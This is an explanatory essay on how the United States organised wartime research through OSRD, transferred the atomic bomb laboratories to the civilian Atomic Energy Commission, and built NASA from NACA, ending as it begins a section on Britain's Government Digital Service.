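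Many scientists did not stay on their own campuses for long. Chemists scattered across the country found it hard to keep up with one another's work, so OSRD gradually gathered them in larger centres. Radar and rocket researchers needed airfields or firing ranges from the beginning. By 1945 MIT's Radiation Laboratory employed people from 69 academic institutions. The contract still let scientists who moved remain university employees, since a physicist who came to the laboratory from another university went onto MIT's payroll and did not have to join the civil service.

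Drug companies were harder to recruit. Many that joined the malaria programme never signed a contract, perhaps because of the patent terms, and submitted their compounds in confidence. The programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but troops eventually used atabrine, which was already on sale before the war. Companies that made natural penicillin paid for their own development, while the medical committee supplied information, organised clinical trials and helped them get equipment. Their output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for about 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. An OSRD programme to synthesise penicillin produced no usable drug during the war.

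### Who received the money

At its peak OSRD had about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time paid employees. It spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat compiled the figures in the next table from OSRD's contract records. The last column shows which contractors had links to the committee's founding members.

| Contractor | Contracts ($ million) | Share of total | Link to the committee |
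|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 106.8 | 23.1% | Compton was its president; Bush was a former vice-president |
| Caltech | 76.6 | 16.6% | Tolman worked there |
| Harvard | 29.1 | 6.3% | Conant was its president |
| Columbia | 27.1 | 5.9% | None |
| Western Electric | 15.2 | 3.3% | Part-owner of Bell Laboratories, which Jewett headed |
| University of California | 14.6 | 3.2% | None |

These shares imply a total of about $462 million, somewhat less than OSRD's overall spending. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 per cent of the $462 million, and the ten largest companies received 12.5 per cent. Three universities that each had their president or a professor on the committee received 46 per cent. Compton's position was especially awkward because he supervised the radar division while his own university ran the radar laboratory.

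The committee's leaders expected and received criticism, which they answered mainly by citing the need for speed. They looked for institutions that could do the work with the fewest new people, buildings and machines, and gave little weight to cost or to spreading contracts around the country. In 1940 this approach was likely to favour places like MIT and Caltech, and the committee had recruited its members from the same small group of leading institutions.

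Baxter adds that a university which hosted a laboratory did not necessarily control it or fill it with its own staff. DuBridge, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, came from the University of Rochester, and his deputy came from the University of Illinois. By the end of the war only one MIT professor sat on the laboratory's steering committee. Harvard's radio laboratory, which worked on jamming enemy radar, had a director from Stanford and more staff from California institutions than from Harvard. Baxter argues that the government's money paid for weapons and was never meant to help the universities.

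This is good evidence that MIT did not simply use the contract to pay its own professors, but it does not show that the committee compared MIT fairly with other universities. The defence also comes largely from insiders. Baxter was OSRD's official historian, and Irvin Stewart, the main source on how it chose contractors, was its executive secretary. Although the universities could not make a profit, they could still gain equipment, reputation and experienced researchers.

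### Long-run effects and the limits of the model

Research suggests that the places that received OSRD contracts gained a good deal after the war. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on every invention that OSRD funded to study how the wartime spending affected later American innovation. OSRD's contractors had produced nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents, so Gross and Sampat could track the places and technologies that had received support through the following decades.

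Gross and Sampat found that OSRD's wartime spending stimulated clusters of technology companies and researchers around the country and led to more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to the advantages of working close to others in the same field, which let an early lead grow after the wartime money stopped. The spending also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies OSRD funded.

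These effects are hard to separate from OSRD's choice of contractors, because it deliberately picked strong institutions, and some of their regions would probably have prospered without its contracts. Even so, the findings weaken the claim that universities gained nothing. Massachusetts alone received almost a third of the money for weapons research, and a region can benefit from a contract even if its university makes no profit on it.

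Long-run growth does not show that contracting was the best way to win a war, but Baxter offers some evidence by comparing OSRD with the German and Japanese systems. Germany left most academic scientists out of war research in the early years because it expected a short war, and it drafted thousands of them into the armed forces. Japan's Army and Navy gave small grants to individual scientists and told them little about the problems they were supposed to solve. Both countries fell behind in microwave radar. They also had other disadvantages, and Baxter was writing an official history for the winning side, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

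Gross and Sampat think OSRD's model is most useful in an acute crisis that raises many technical problems at once. Policymakers more often cite the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that took over OSRD's atomic work in 1943, but that project had one goal and one customer. During the Covid-19 pandemic the American government concentrated on vaccines, but Gross and Sampat argue that a single agency could also have coordinated research on treatments, tests and ways to limit the spread of the disease.

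They also see limits to OSRD as a model. OSRD could move quickly partly because earlier research had already supplied much of the basic science. Its main customer, the military, worked closely with the researchers and could order its people to adopt the results. General Douglas MacArthur, for example, more or less ordered his troops to take atabrine. Climate technology, by contrast, has to suit a vast number of private users around the world, many of whom have already paid for older equipment. Political divisions made it harder to coordinate a response to Covid-19 than it had been to coordinate the war effort.

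The United States has far more research capacity than it did in 1940, including nearly 300 active research universities and several large funding agencies. A new OSRD would have to work alongside them. But Gross and Sampat note that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, was slow to redirect its money when the pandemic began. They suggest giving existing agencies special contracts or grants for emergencies, or designing a separate research agency that the government could activate in a crisis.

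## How a civilian commission took over the atomic bomb laboratories

The Army's Manhattan Project built the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945. On 1 January 1947 the Army handed the project's laboratories, plants and staff to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency. Unlike OSRD, the commission inherited a programme that had already produced a weapon, but it still needed more than a year to get weapons research working properly again.

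The main account of these years is *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) had complete access to its files. They write that the commission never made them change an interpretation, although they had to leave out classified facts, including the number of bombs. A bibliographical note from The President and the Bomb, *hewlett and duncan 1969*, nevertheless recommends treating the work as a "first draft" because, by Hewlett's own account, officials could modify it.

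### The fight over military control

In the autumn of 1945 the War Department supported a bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency. Many Manhattan Project scientists opposed it because they feared the Army would maintain wartime secrecy and restrict research. Senator Brien McMahon sponsored a rival bill for civilian control. Supporters of the Army argued that it had built the bomb, might have to use it and could best protect its secrets. Their opponents replied that atomic energy might also supply electricity, and that elected civilians should control so destructive a weapon.

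Congress settled on a civilian commission but gave the armed forces a Military Liaison Committee, through which officers could follow its work on weapons. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Its main terms were:

- Five full-time civilian commissioners would run the programme, with a general manager under them.
- The government would have a monopoly of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.
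- The President would decide at least once a year how much material and how many weapons to make, and could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.
- Nine outside experts would form a General Advisory Committee on scientific and technical questions.
- The commission could hire staff outside the civil service rules where it thought this necessary, but the FBI had to investigate them.

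Truman named the commissioners in October. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Only one of the five, the physicist Robert Bacher, had worked on the bomb.

The commissioners had already taken charge when the Senate began hearings on their appointments in late January 1947. Senator Kenneth McKellar accused Lilienthal of sheltering Communists at the Tennessee Valley Authority, and several Republicans argued that he was too left-wing to be trusted with the bomb. On 3 April the Senate voted 52 to 38 against sending the nominations back to committee, and it held the final vote six days later. While they waited for confirmation, the commissioners put off some important business, including talks with the national leaders of the unions at Oak Ridge, where workers produced uranium for bombs.

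### What changed hands

The *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) lists the installations the commission received. Private companies and universities ran nearly all of them as operating contractors, meaning they managed government property and employed the workforce under contract.

| Site | Work | Operating contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: gaseous-diffusion plant | Separating uranium 235, the form needed for bombs | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals |
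| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic plant | Separating uranium 235 by another method | Tennessee Eastman |
| Oak Ridge: Clinton Laboratories | Nuclear research | Monsanto |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | General Electric |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and making weapons | University of California |
| Argonne National Laboratory, Chicago | Research, mainly on reactors | University of Chicago |
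| Radiation Laboratory, Berkeley (mostly university property) | Physics research | University of California |

Two more laboratories and a plant for bomb components were under construction.

According to Hewlett and Duncan, the staff consisted of more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees. The commission's report lists more than 50,000 contractor employees in December 1946. On either count, more than four in five people worked for a company or university and kept the same employer after the transfer. The executive order published by the Office of the Federal Register transferred the Army project's civilian staff to the commission, except for anyone the commission and the Secretary of War agreed to leave out.

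The commission also received the bombs, the stocks of uranium and plutonium, and three towns. At Oak Ridge, the government owned the houses, shops and schools used by 40,000 people, and nobody could visit without a pass.

Some of the equipment was no longer in use. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project, closed one uranium plant in September 1945 and put part of another on standby, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Long operation had made the graphite inside all three of Hanford's reactors swell and bend the tubes that held the uranium fuel, so in early 1946 the Army shut down the oldest reactor and ran the other two at reduced power to make them last.

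### What the Army could not hand over

Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos in 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, had returned to university work. His successor, the physicist Norris Bradbury, had fewer experienced people and no clear instructions about what to do next.

The scientists who left also took knowledge that nobody had written down. In the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki, carefully shaped blocks of high explosive, called lenses, squeezed a plutonium core. A small device at the centre, the initiator, then released neutrons to start the chain reaction. The wartime team had made only a few such bombs, often by trial and error. The team left behind thousands of detailed reports, some equipment and some experienced technicians, but no production lines or printed operating manuals.

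This made it hard even to copy the existing bomb. Bradbury's staff knew the lenses had worked in 1945, but they did not know which features had been essential or how much a new lens could safely differ. The Navy was now casting explosives at Inyokern in California, and nobody could be sure that its lenses would behave like those from Los Alamos. Restarting production had also introduced small changes into other parts, and Bradbury worried that these might together make the weapon unreliable.

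The commission could not rely on old bomb parts indefinitely. The initiators contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in about twenty weeks, so it had to keep making more polonium at Hanford. The civilian teams that had assembled the wartime bombs had also broken up, and the Army had not finished training their replacements.

### The report to Truman

Lilienthal and his colleagues took this news to the White House on 3 April 1947. In their written report, they called the supply of bombs "very small" and left a blank for the number, which Lilienthal told Truman aloud. None of the bombs was assembled, and research published by the historian David Rosenberg in 1982 suggests there were probably enough parts for about seven.

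The report also described the failing reactors at Hanford and a shortage of uranium ore, most of which came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo. Hanford made the shortage worse because its chemical plants recovered plutonium from the used reactor fuel but sent the remaining uranium into underground tanks with the radioactive waste.

The gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was producing uranium 235 reliably, but the only bomb design that used it, that of the Hiroshima bomb, was extremely inefficient. The commission therefore needed better designs as well as more material.

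### Keeping the contractors

The Act allowed the commission to run every site with its own employees, but the commissioners decided before the transfer to keep the contractors, partly because they had enough problems already. Lilienthal also believed, from his years in Tennessee, that people close to the work made better decisions than officials at a distant headquarters. The general manager, Carroll Wilson, who had been Bush's assistant during the war, extended the University of California's contract for Los Alamos to July 1948 and offered Monsanto a four-year extension.

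The commission kept General Electric as the contractor at Hanford but cut back its plans for nuclear power. The company had taken over Hanford after Groves promised it a new atomic laboratory at Schenectady, New York. It was eager to develop nuclear power there and proposed to spend $36 million on the site. In April 1947 Wilson cut this to the original $20 million and told the company to concentrate on two new reactors for Hanford and on Redox, a chemical process that would recover the uranium as well as the plutonium.

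Military advisers soon questioned whether the commission was managing this work well. Admiral William Parsons, a veteran of the wartime project, concluded that the old reactors were more likely to decline gradually than to fail without warning, which weakened the case for rushing to replace them. Admiral Thorvald Solberg visited Hanford in August and found several groups working on Redox without a common plan. When Walter Williams, the commission's head of production, estimated that a Redox plant would take three years, Groves objected that the entire Manhattan Project had taken no longer. Williams replied that Redox had lacked direction under the Army and that only the commission had given it a clear one.

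### Advisers from the wartime project

The General Advisory Committee allowed the commission to consult some of the scientists it had lost. Truman appointed nine members, including Oppenheimer, Conant, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had helped to discover plutonium. All nine had taken part in the wartime programme, and they elected Oppenheimer chairman. They met about every two months and advised on policy, leaving daily operations to Wilson's staff.

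In February 1947 the committee had to set priorities. Oppenheimer was reluctant to rank reactors for electricity below weapons, because he hoped atomic power would change how the public thought about the subject. Fermi shared the hope but believed the international situation made weapons more urgent, and most of the others agreed. By the end of March they had put the revival of Los Alamos first, Redox second and the new Hanford reactors third. Wilson used their opinion to support his demands on General Electric the following week.

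Hewlett and Duncan judge that the committee's influence was almost overriding at this point, since the commissioners were still waiting for the Senate to confirm them and most of them knew little about the technology. The commission could therefore challenge a contractor's plans within four months of the transfer, but only by relying on part-time advisers.

The committee could also be wrong. Some members thought that Bradbury lacked the stature to lead a weapons laboratory and that his staff was less brilliant than the wartime team, but he kept the job and the laboratory recovered under him.

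### Rebuilding Los Alamos

In April 1947 Oppenheimer took several committee members to Los Alamos to answer questions that had held up work for more than a year. Bradbury wanted to know, for example, how to balance the size of an explosion against the amount of scarce material it used. The visitors discussed the designs openly with a large group of his staff and recommended testing new ones the following spring. Truman approved the tests on 27 June.

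Bradbury's scientists now had a purpose and a deadline. Some tested new ways to cast explosives in the desert, while others wrote specifications and manuals for the nuclear cores. At Sandia, a branch of the laboratory near Albuquerque, engineers built mock-ups of the bombs to work out exact specifications for each part. They also taught Army officers to assemble the weapons. Much of this work turned what a few people had learned during the war into instructions that others could follow.

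Pay and housing improved more slowly. Wallace Sayre, a professor of public administration, advised the commission that the Act allowed it to set up its own personnel system. The commissioners liked the idea but moved cautiously, because Congress was hostile to such systems. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, already objected to the commission's top salaries, including the $14,000 a year paid to its chief lawyer, which was $4,000 more than an assistant attorney general earned. These salaries did little for the Los Alamos scientists, who worked for the University of California.

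Wilson promised normal living conditions at Los Alamos. When its new manager, Carroll Tyler, arrived in July, the town had about 7,000 residents, one school and almost no private telephones. The Army had just finished 300 permanent houses, but most people still lived in temporary wartime buildings. Tyler could not consider hiring more staff until there was housing for them. The scientists' morale had already improved by then, which suggests that clear, important work did more than housing to restart the laboratory.

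### The Sandstone tests

The Sandstone tests took place at Eniwetok, a ring of islands in the Pacific, on 15 April, 1 May and 15 May 1948. Los Alamos directed the science, and the armed forces planned to supply almost 10,000 people as well as ships and aircraft. The plan also required evacuating 140 islanders.

All three bombs exploded. The first had the force of 37,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 tons at Nagasaki. Pilotless aircraft collected samples from the radioactive cloud, and other planes carried them to Los Alamos in less than thirty hours so that chemists could analyse them before the short-lived substances decayed. The early results confirmed the new design principles. Bradbury told the commissioners in May that the tests had made almost every component of the stockpiled weapons obsolete.

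The Sandstone tests are strong evidence that Los Alamos could design weapons again. The wartime team had left a bomb that its successors could barely reproduce, but fifteen months after the transfer a largely new group had improved on it.

The country's capacity to deliver bombs in a war was much weaker. As tension with the Soviet Union rose over Berlin in the spring of 1948, Commissioner Lewis Strauss warned against sending all the assembly teams to the tests at Eniwetok, where a surprise attack might kill them. Officials also discussed postponing the tests to save the few bombs they had.

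### Loyalty checks and custody of the bombs

Groves had told Lilienthal in November 1946 that wartime pressure had forced him to hire some people with questionable backgrounds, and suggested that the new FBI investigations would give the commission a good reason to dismiss them. The commission had no agreed standard for judging such cases and was reluctant to dismiss people who had served the project throughout the war.

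The commission first had to clear its new recruits. From February 1947, the FBI had to fully investigate all the commission's own employees, and any contractor's employee who would handle secret atomic data, before they could start work. The security office expected each investigation to take four weeks, but with thousands of forms to process, the wait soon grew to six weeks or more. At Sandia, Bradbury's staff found promising candidates who could not afford to wait without pay.

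In March the FBI sent Lilienthal a file on Oppenheimer, whose brother had been a Communist. Conant and Bush assured Lilienthal that Groves had known these facts when he chose Oppenheimer in 1942. Oppenheimer remained chairman of the advisory committee. If the commission had replaced him, it would have lost its best source of advice on Los Alamos.

The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs. They guarded the storage sites and were learning to assemble the weapons, but the commission kept legal custody. The two sides argued their cases at Sandia and Los Alamos in May 1948. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the armed forces' atomic weapons organisation, argued that a commander could not depend on a weapon that civilians controlled, and that the men who would use a bomb should also maintain it. Bradbury replied that inspecting stored bombs helped his scientists improve them, and that after the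 Sandstone tests he would have to replace so many parts that the weapons would keep returning to the laboratory anyway.

Bradbury's argument was practical and might have weakened as soldiers gained experience. Oppenheimer's committee thought the soldiers could eventually learn the work and suggested transferring part of the stockpile. Lilienthal's main concern, however, was civilian authority over the bomb. He also told the Secretary of Defense that tests had shown a presidential order could reach Sandia within thirty minutes. Truman decided in July to leave custody with the commission.

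### The charge of mismanagement in 1949

Hickenlooper had defended Lilienthal against McKellar in 1947, although he already worried about salaries and security. In May 1949 he accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and called for his resignation. The joint committee held hearings that summer on matters such as uranium missing from Argonne and a research fellowship awarded to a Communist student. The commission asked the committee to judge it by results, and compared the condition of its weapons and plants with what it had inherited. The committee's majority rejected Hickenlooper's charge in October.

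By then the commission had tested better bombs and revived Los Alamos, so its comparison was a fair answer to the general charge. It did not excuse poor record-keeping at Argonne or the slow start on Redox. Hewlett and Duncan nevertheless treat the hearings and the first Soviet atomic test that August as the beginning of the end of Lilienthal's time in charge. He left the following year.

### What survived the change of owner

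The gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge fared best in the transfer because its process was built into the equipment, Carbide continued to run it, and the government still wanted the same product. The University of California also kept its contract to run Los Alamos, but the work there had depended on scientists who were free to leave and take their knowledge with them.

Many of the scientists who had designed the wartime reactors still worked at the Clinton Laboratories, also in Oak Ridge, under the physicist Eugene Wigner. They wanted to return to basic research, while Monsanto, which had taken over the laboratories from the University of Chicago in 1946, was trying to build a reactor for electric power. The officials who oversaw Monsanto's contract had little guidance from Washington and kept applying the Army's wartime rules.

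In March 1947 those officials stopped one of Wigner's experiments under a safety order that Groves had issued after a fatal accident at Los Alamos. Wigner thought the order had lapsed. Two weeks later he got permission to continue, but by then he and Monsanto had lost confidence in the laboratory's future. Monsanto withdrew from running it that year. The transfer had kept Wigner's team together but had not given it an agreed purpose, which the commission had to supply.

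## How NASA was built around an existing research agency

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the Army's bomb laboratories eleven years earlier, NASA was a civilian agency that the American government formed from existing organisations. Almost all of its first employees had worked the day before for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the research agency that Vannevar Bush had chaired in 1940. They knew how aircraft and missiles behave in flight, but few had managed a large contract.

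*An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (Rosholt, 1966) gives a detailed account of these years. NASA paid for the research, though James Webb, who ran the agency from 1961, disputed some of the book's conclusions in its foreword. The diary of T. Keith Glennan, NASA's first head, is a weaker source for the opening months because he says he began recording the events of 1958 and 1959 in 1963, working from old appointment cards (NASA, 2023).

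### From Sputnik to the Space Act

In October 1957 the US Army, Navy and Air Force were each developing missiles, but the country had no overall space programme. The Navy also ran Vanguard, a scientific project to put a 20-pound satellite into orbit, with low priority and a small budget. A month after launching Sputnik, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite that weighed over 1,100 pounds and carried a dog, and many Americans began to fear that their country had fallen behind in missiles.

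The Army responded fastest. On 8 November 1957 the Secretary of Defense told it to prepare a satellite launch, and twelve weeks later, on 31 January 1958, it put Explorer 1 into orbit. The rocket came from a group under Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 missile during the Second World War. The group worked with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the Army owned and Caltech ran under contract.

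President Eisenhower still had to decide who should run a permanent space programme. The armed forces had most of the rockets, and their supporters argued that the Soviet lead was a military threat. Eisenhower's advisers wanted a civilian, scientific programme and thought the Defense Department was already busy with missiles. Senator Clinton Anderson proposed giving much of the work to the Atomic Energy Commission. The advisers replied that the commission's technology had too little to do with spaceflight and that an agency with a single head would work better. They also rejected a new department of science because it would take too long to set up.

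In December 1957 NACA's director, the physicist Hugh Dryden, invited the agency's younger managers to dinner to find out whether they wanted NACA to move into space. He left out their immediate superiors so that they could speak freely, and they were overwhelmingly in favour. In January 1958 Dryden proposed that NACA share the space programme with the Defense Department and two scientific bodies. In February NACA drew up a plan to expand from 8,000 to 17,000 staff in three years.

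Eisenhower's advisers preferred to put one agency in charge. On 5 March 1958 they recommended building it around NACA, which had laboratories, a large technical staff and a long record of working with the military. Their memorandum also listed NACA's weaknesses:

- It had little experience of large development contracts.
- It could not quickly mount the kind of demonstration that might restore American prestige.
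- Civil service rules limited whom it could hire and what it could pay.
- Its procedures suited a much smaller budget.

Eisenhower agreed the same day. Officials drafted the bill in under a month to get it to Congress before the Easter recess. They did not show it to the Defense Department until the end of March. Congress, which was more worried about defence than the President's advisers were, added a space council under the President and a committee to link NASA with the armed forces. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July.

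Most people had expected Dryden to run the new agency. But on 1 August he told a House committee that he did not want to spend large sums on a crash programme with uncertain results, and several members thought him too cautious. Eisenhower appointed Glennan, a university president who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, and made Dryden Glennan's deputy.

### What the aeronautics staff could and could not do

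NACA started in 1915 with $5,000. By 1958 it had about 8,000 employees and research facilities that had cost $300 million. Its oldest laboratory, Langley in Virginia, had 3,200 staff and studied aerodynamics and aircraft structures. The Lewis laboratory in Cleveland, with 2,700, worked on engines, and the Ames laboratory in California, with 1,450, concentrated on high-speed flight.

These researchers were very good at testing. They put models in wind tunnels, launched small rockets that radioed back measurements, and flew experimental aircraft. They often designed the test equipment themselves, including a new kind of wind tunnel at Langley for speeds close to the speed of sound. NACA had also helped design missile nose cones and the X-15, a rocket plane meant to reach the edge of space. NACA estimated that nearly half of its work at the time of Sputnik had some bearing on space, although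 this work cost less than $35 million a year.

NACA spent almost all its money in its own laboratories, usually on problems that aircraft companies or the armed forces had brought to it. Developing a spacecraft required different skills. Somebody had to decide what to build, choose companies to build it, and make sure parts from different suppliers arrived on time and worked together. Vanguard, which nobody considered a large project, cost $110 million, about as much as NACA's annual budget.

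NACA was also a cautious organisation that took pride in returning some of its money to the Treasury each year. *NASA Gets Under Way* claims that it showed none of this caution in the autumn of 1958. Dryden had already brought Abe Silverstein from the Lewis laboratory to Washington that spring, before Congress passed the Act, to plan a flight programme. But Glennan did not want to rely on NACA's view of itself, so in October he hired the consultants McKinsey & Company to study how NASA should organise its headquarters. They warned that it would be exceedingly dangerous to assume NACA's existing staff and support services would be enough.

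### The groups that NASA absorbed

NASA acquired much of the missing experience by taking over other people's teams. Until the end of 1958 the President could transfer space work from another agency simply by informing Congress. After that, Congress had sixty days to block a transfer. Rosholt gives the dates and sizes of the main ones:

| Date | What NASA received | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1958 | NACA | 7,966 |
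| 30 November 1958 | The Vanguard team, from the Naval Research Laboratory | 148 |
| 28 December 1958 | Scientists who studied the upper atmosphere with rockets, from the same laboratory | 46 |
| 31 December 1958 | The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, from the Army | About 2,300, who remained Caltech employees |
| 1 July 1960 | Von Braun's rocket group, from the Army | 3,989 |

On its opening day, NASA took legal charge of Vanguard, along with lunar probes, satellites and engine projects that the Defense Department had begun. It immediately handed Vanguard back to the naval laboratory to run until the two sides could agree on the details.

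Von Braun's group was much harder to get. In October 1958, Glennan asked for about half of it and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Army objected that splitting the group would wreck it and endanger missile work, and someone leaked the dispute to the *Baltimore Sun*. The President's space council settled on a compromise in which NASA got the laboratory and the Army kept von Braun's group but agreed to do work for NASA.

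A year later the Army had less reason to resist. The group's future now depended on Saturn, a rocket that combined eight engines to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The Army had no military use for a rocket that large, and the Defense Department was thinking of giving Saturn to the Air Force. NASA needed a powerful rocket for its later missions, so in October 1959 Eisenhower agreed to transfer both Saturn and the group to NASA.

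The move took another eight months, largely because von Braun's engineers depended on the Army for accounting, purchasing, warehouses and security. NASA's negotiators calculated that the Army used 1,347 person-years of labour annually to support about 4,200 technical staff. NASA therefore had to create an administrative office at Huntsville, Alabama, before it could receive the engineers. According to *Managing Saturn*, von Braun's team, which was used to one main project at a time, also had to start handling several. By the end of 1960 the new Marshall Space Flight Center at Huntsville had 5,367 employees, about a third of NASA's total.

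### Exempt posts

The Space Act let Glennan fill 260 posts outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. The highest ordinary civil service salary was $17,500 a year, but he could pay up to $19,000 in 250 of these posts and up to $21,000 in the other ten. He could also start newly recruited scientists and engineers two grades above the usual level.

The extra money was modest compared with what industry could offer. The posts may have mattered more because the law did not say what they were for. In most agencies, rules that fixed the senior jobs and their salaries also tended to fix the organisation, but Glennan could create, change or abolish jobs as his plans developed. He brought in outsiders as his chief lawyer and head of administration, and a procurement specialist from the Air Force to run purchasing.

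The government's chief auditor ruled that the 260 posts included 90 similar ones for which NACA already had authority, so NASA gained only 170. Glennan was also careful with the posts, setting up 115 by late October and appointing only about a third of the people his managers recommended. Rosholt has little doubt that the exemption helped NASA attract and keep able people, but he does not compare its recruitment with that of an agency without such posts.

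### Engineers as informed buyers

Glennan's officials chose to buy under the same law as the Defense Department, since aerospace companies already knew its rules. That law allowed two methods. For a product that it could describe exactly, NASA advertised for bids and took the lowest acceptable one. For research and development it negotiated, and about 90 per cent of its purchasing money went this way:

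1. The engineers who needed the work described it in a formal request.
2. A purchasing specialist listed possible suppliers and recommended a type of contract.
3. NASA invited proposals from companies that it thought capable.
4. Technical, administrative and legal staff assessed each design, its cost, and the company's people and management.
5. NASA chose a company and negotiated terms, usually repaying its costs and adding a fixed fee.
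6. Engineers and contract staff followed the work and approved changes.

NASA needed enough engineers of its own to write requirements, compare designs and challenge contractors' explanations, because a contract that repays costs gives a company little reason to save money. An engineer who has built a fuel pump is more likely than a lawyer or accountant to be able to tell whether a delay in developing one is reasonable.

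The laboratories of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics supplied many of NASA's early staff. At the Huntsville centre, Wernher von Braun wanted his engineers to keep doing practical technical work themselves, a policy he called "dirty hands". The policy caused friction with NASA headquarters, which often complained about the centre's independence and its preference for doing work itself.

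Contracting grew enormously after May 1961, when President Kennedy asked Congress to support a Moon landing before the end of the decade. According to *The Program Management Concept*, the size and timetable of the Apollo programme forced NASA to contract out most of the detailed work. With a few important exceptions, NASA's scientists and engineers did not build the equipment that flew. In 1965, about 377,000 people worked on NASA programmes for contractors and universities, about eleven times NASA's own staff of about 34,000.

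Webb describes in his foreword how the agency's leaders tried to keep control. For every competitively negotiated contract of $5 million or more, he, Dryden and the general manager, Robert Seamans, heard a formal presentation from the board that had compared the proposals, questioned its members, and then made the choice themselves. Webb thought this taught the whole agency to expect close scrutiny. He was defending his own system, but the presentations show that NASA's staff had to explain their technical judgements before the agency committed large sums.

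### Launch failures and the road to orbit

NASA's first spacecraft, the lunar probe Pioneer 1, launched ten days after the agency opened. The Air Force had prepared the probe and carried out the launch. Pioneer 1 travelled about 70,000 miles and fell back to Earth, and the next two probes also failed to reach the Moon. The Vanguard rocket was unreliable too. After launching its first satellite in March 1958, it put only two more into orbit in eight attempts.

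Some of these early flights still produced useful science. Pioneer 3, which fell short of the Moon in December 1958, sent back measurements of the Earth's radiation belts, and several satellites returned data in 1959. The first result with an everyday use came from TIROS 1, a weather satellite that had begun as a military project. It went into orbit on 1 April 1960 and sent back pictures of clouds that the Weather Bureau used in its forecasting.

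Project Mercury, which aimed to put a person into orbit, had grown out of NACA's research. A team at Langley designed the capsule, and McDonnell Aircraft built it. Mercury used two existing missiles as its main launchers. The Redstone, from von Braun's group, could lift an astronaut into space for a few minutes, but only the Air Force's larger Atlas could put one into orbit.

| Date | Rocket | Result |
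|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1960 | Atlas | Broke up about a minute after launch |
| 21 November 1960 | Redstone | Rose a few inches and settled back on the pad |
| 31 January 1961 | Redstone | Carried a chimpanzee into space, but flew too high and too far |
| 25 April 1961 | Atlas | Failed to turn onto its course, so the safety officer destroyed it |
| 5 May 1961 | Redstone | Took Alan Shepard into space for a 15-minute flight |
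| 21 July 1961 | Redstone | Took Gus Grissom into space; his capsule sank after landing |
| 13 September 1961 | Atlas | Put an empty capsule into orbit |
| 29 November 1961 | Atlas | Put a chimpanzee into orbit |
| 20 February 1962 | Atlas | Took John Glenn around the Earth three times |

After the chimpanzee's rough flight in January 1961, von Braun's group insisted on testing the Redstone once more without a passenger. The test succeeded on 24 March, but it delayed Shepard's flight, and on 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. NASA's engineers went against their political sponsors' wish for speed, which is good evidence that they used independent judgement.

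In other fields, such as medicine, the agency still depended on outsiders. An advisory committee on biology and medicine pointed out in January 1960 that the armed services had chosen Mercury's medical staff and lent them to NASA. Because these doctors expected to spend their careers in the military, the committee thought their first loyalty would lie there. NASA set up its own life sciences office that March, but by mid-1961 the office had only 16 staff, half the planned number, and its director had resigned.

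### How fast NASA was really created

NASA opened two months after the Space Act became law and put an astronaut into orbit less than three and a half years later. These dates are a poor guide to how quickly a government can create technical capacity, because much of NASA's already existed. Its laboratories had been studying flight for four decades, von Braun's engineers had been building large rockets since before the Second World War, and both of Mercury's main rockets were in development before Sputnik. The strongest evidence is Explorer 1, a satellite the Army put into orbit eight months before NASA opened.

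NASA's budget also grew faster than most new agencies can expect, rising more than sixteenfold in six years. NASA could commit about $310 million in its first financial year, half of it transferred from the Defense Department. By 1965 Congress was giving it more than $5 billion a year.

Inheriting existing organizations did not guarantee NASA's success. The laboratories, the naval scientists and the Army's engineers had different habits and loyalties, and Rosholt considers combining them one of NASA's hardest administrative problems. None of them had run anything on the scale of Apollo. NASA's fastest growth from a small start was in its ability to plan and supervise the work of hundreds of thousands of people outside the agency. NACA had almost none of this ability in 1958, and NASA built it within about seven years, with engineers who already understood much of what they were buying.

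## How small digital teams gained power over large departments

NASA's engineers supervised contractors that NASA paid, but the Government Digital Service (GDS), which the British government set up in 2011, had to change websites and computer systems that belonged to other departments. It had 173 staff in its first year, while most of those departments employed thousands. To succeed, it needed some influence over their spending.

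### Lane Fox's letter

In 2010 each British department published its own websites, and the government had about 750 web addresses. The main site for the public was Directgov, with 28 million visitors a month. Francis Maude, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, asked the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to review Directgov.

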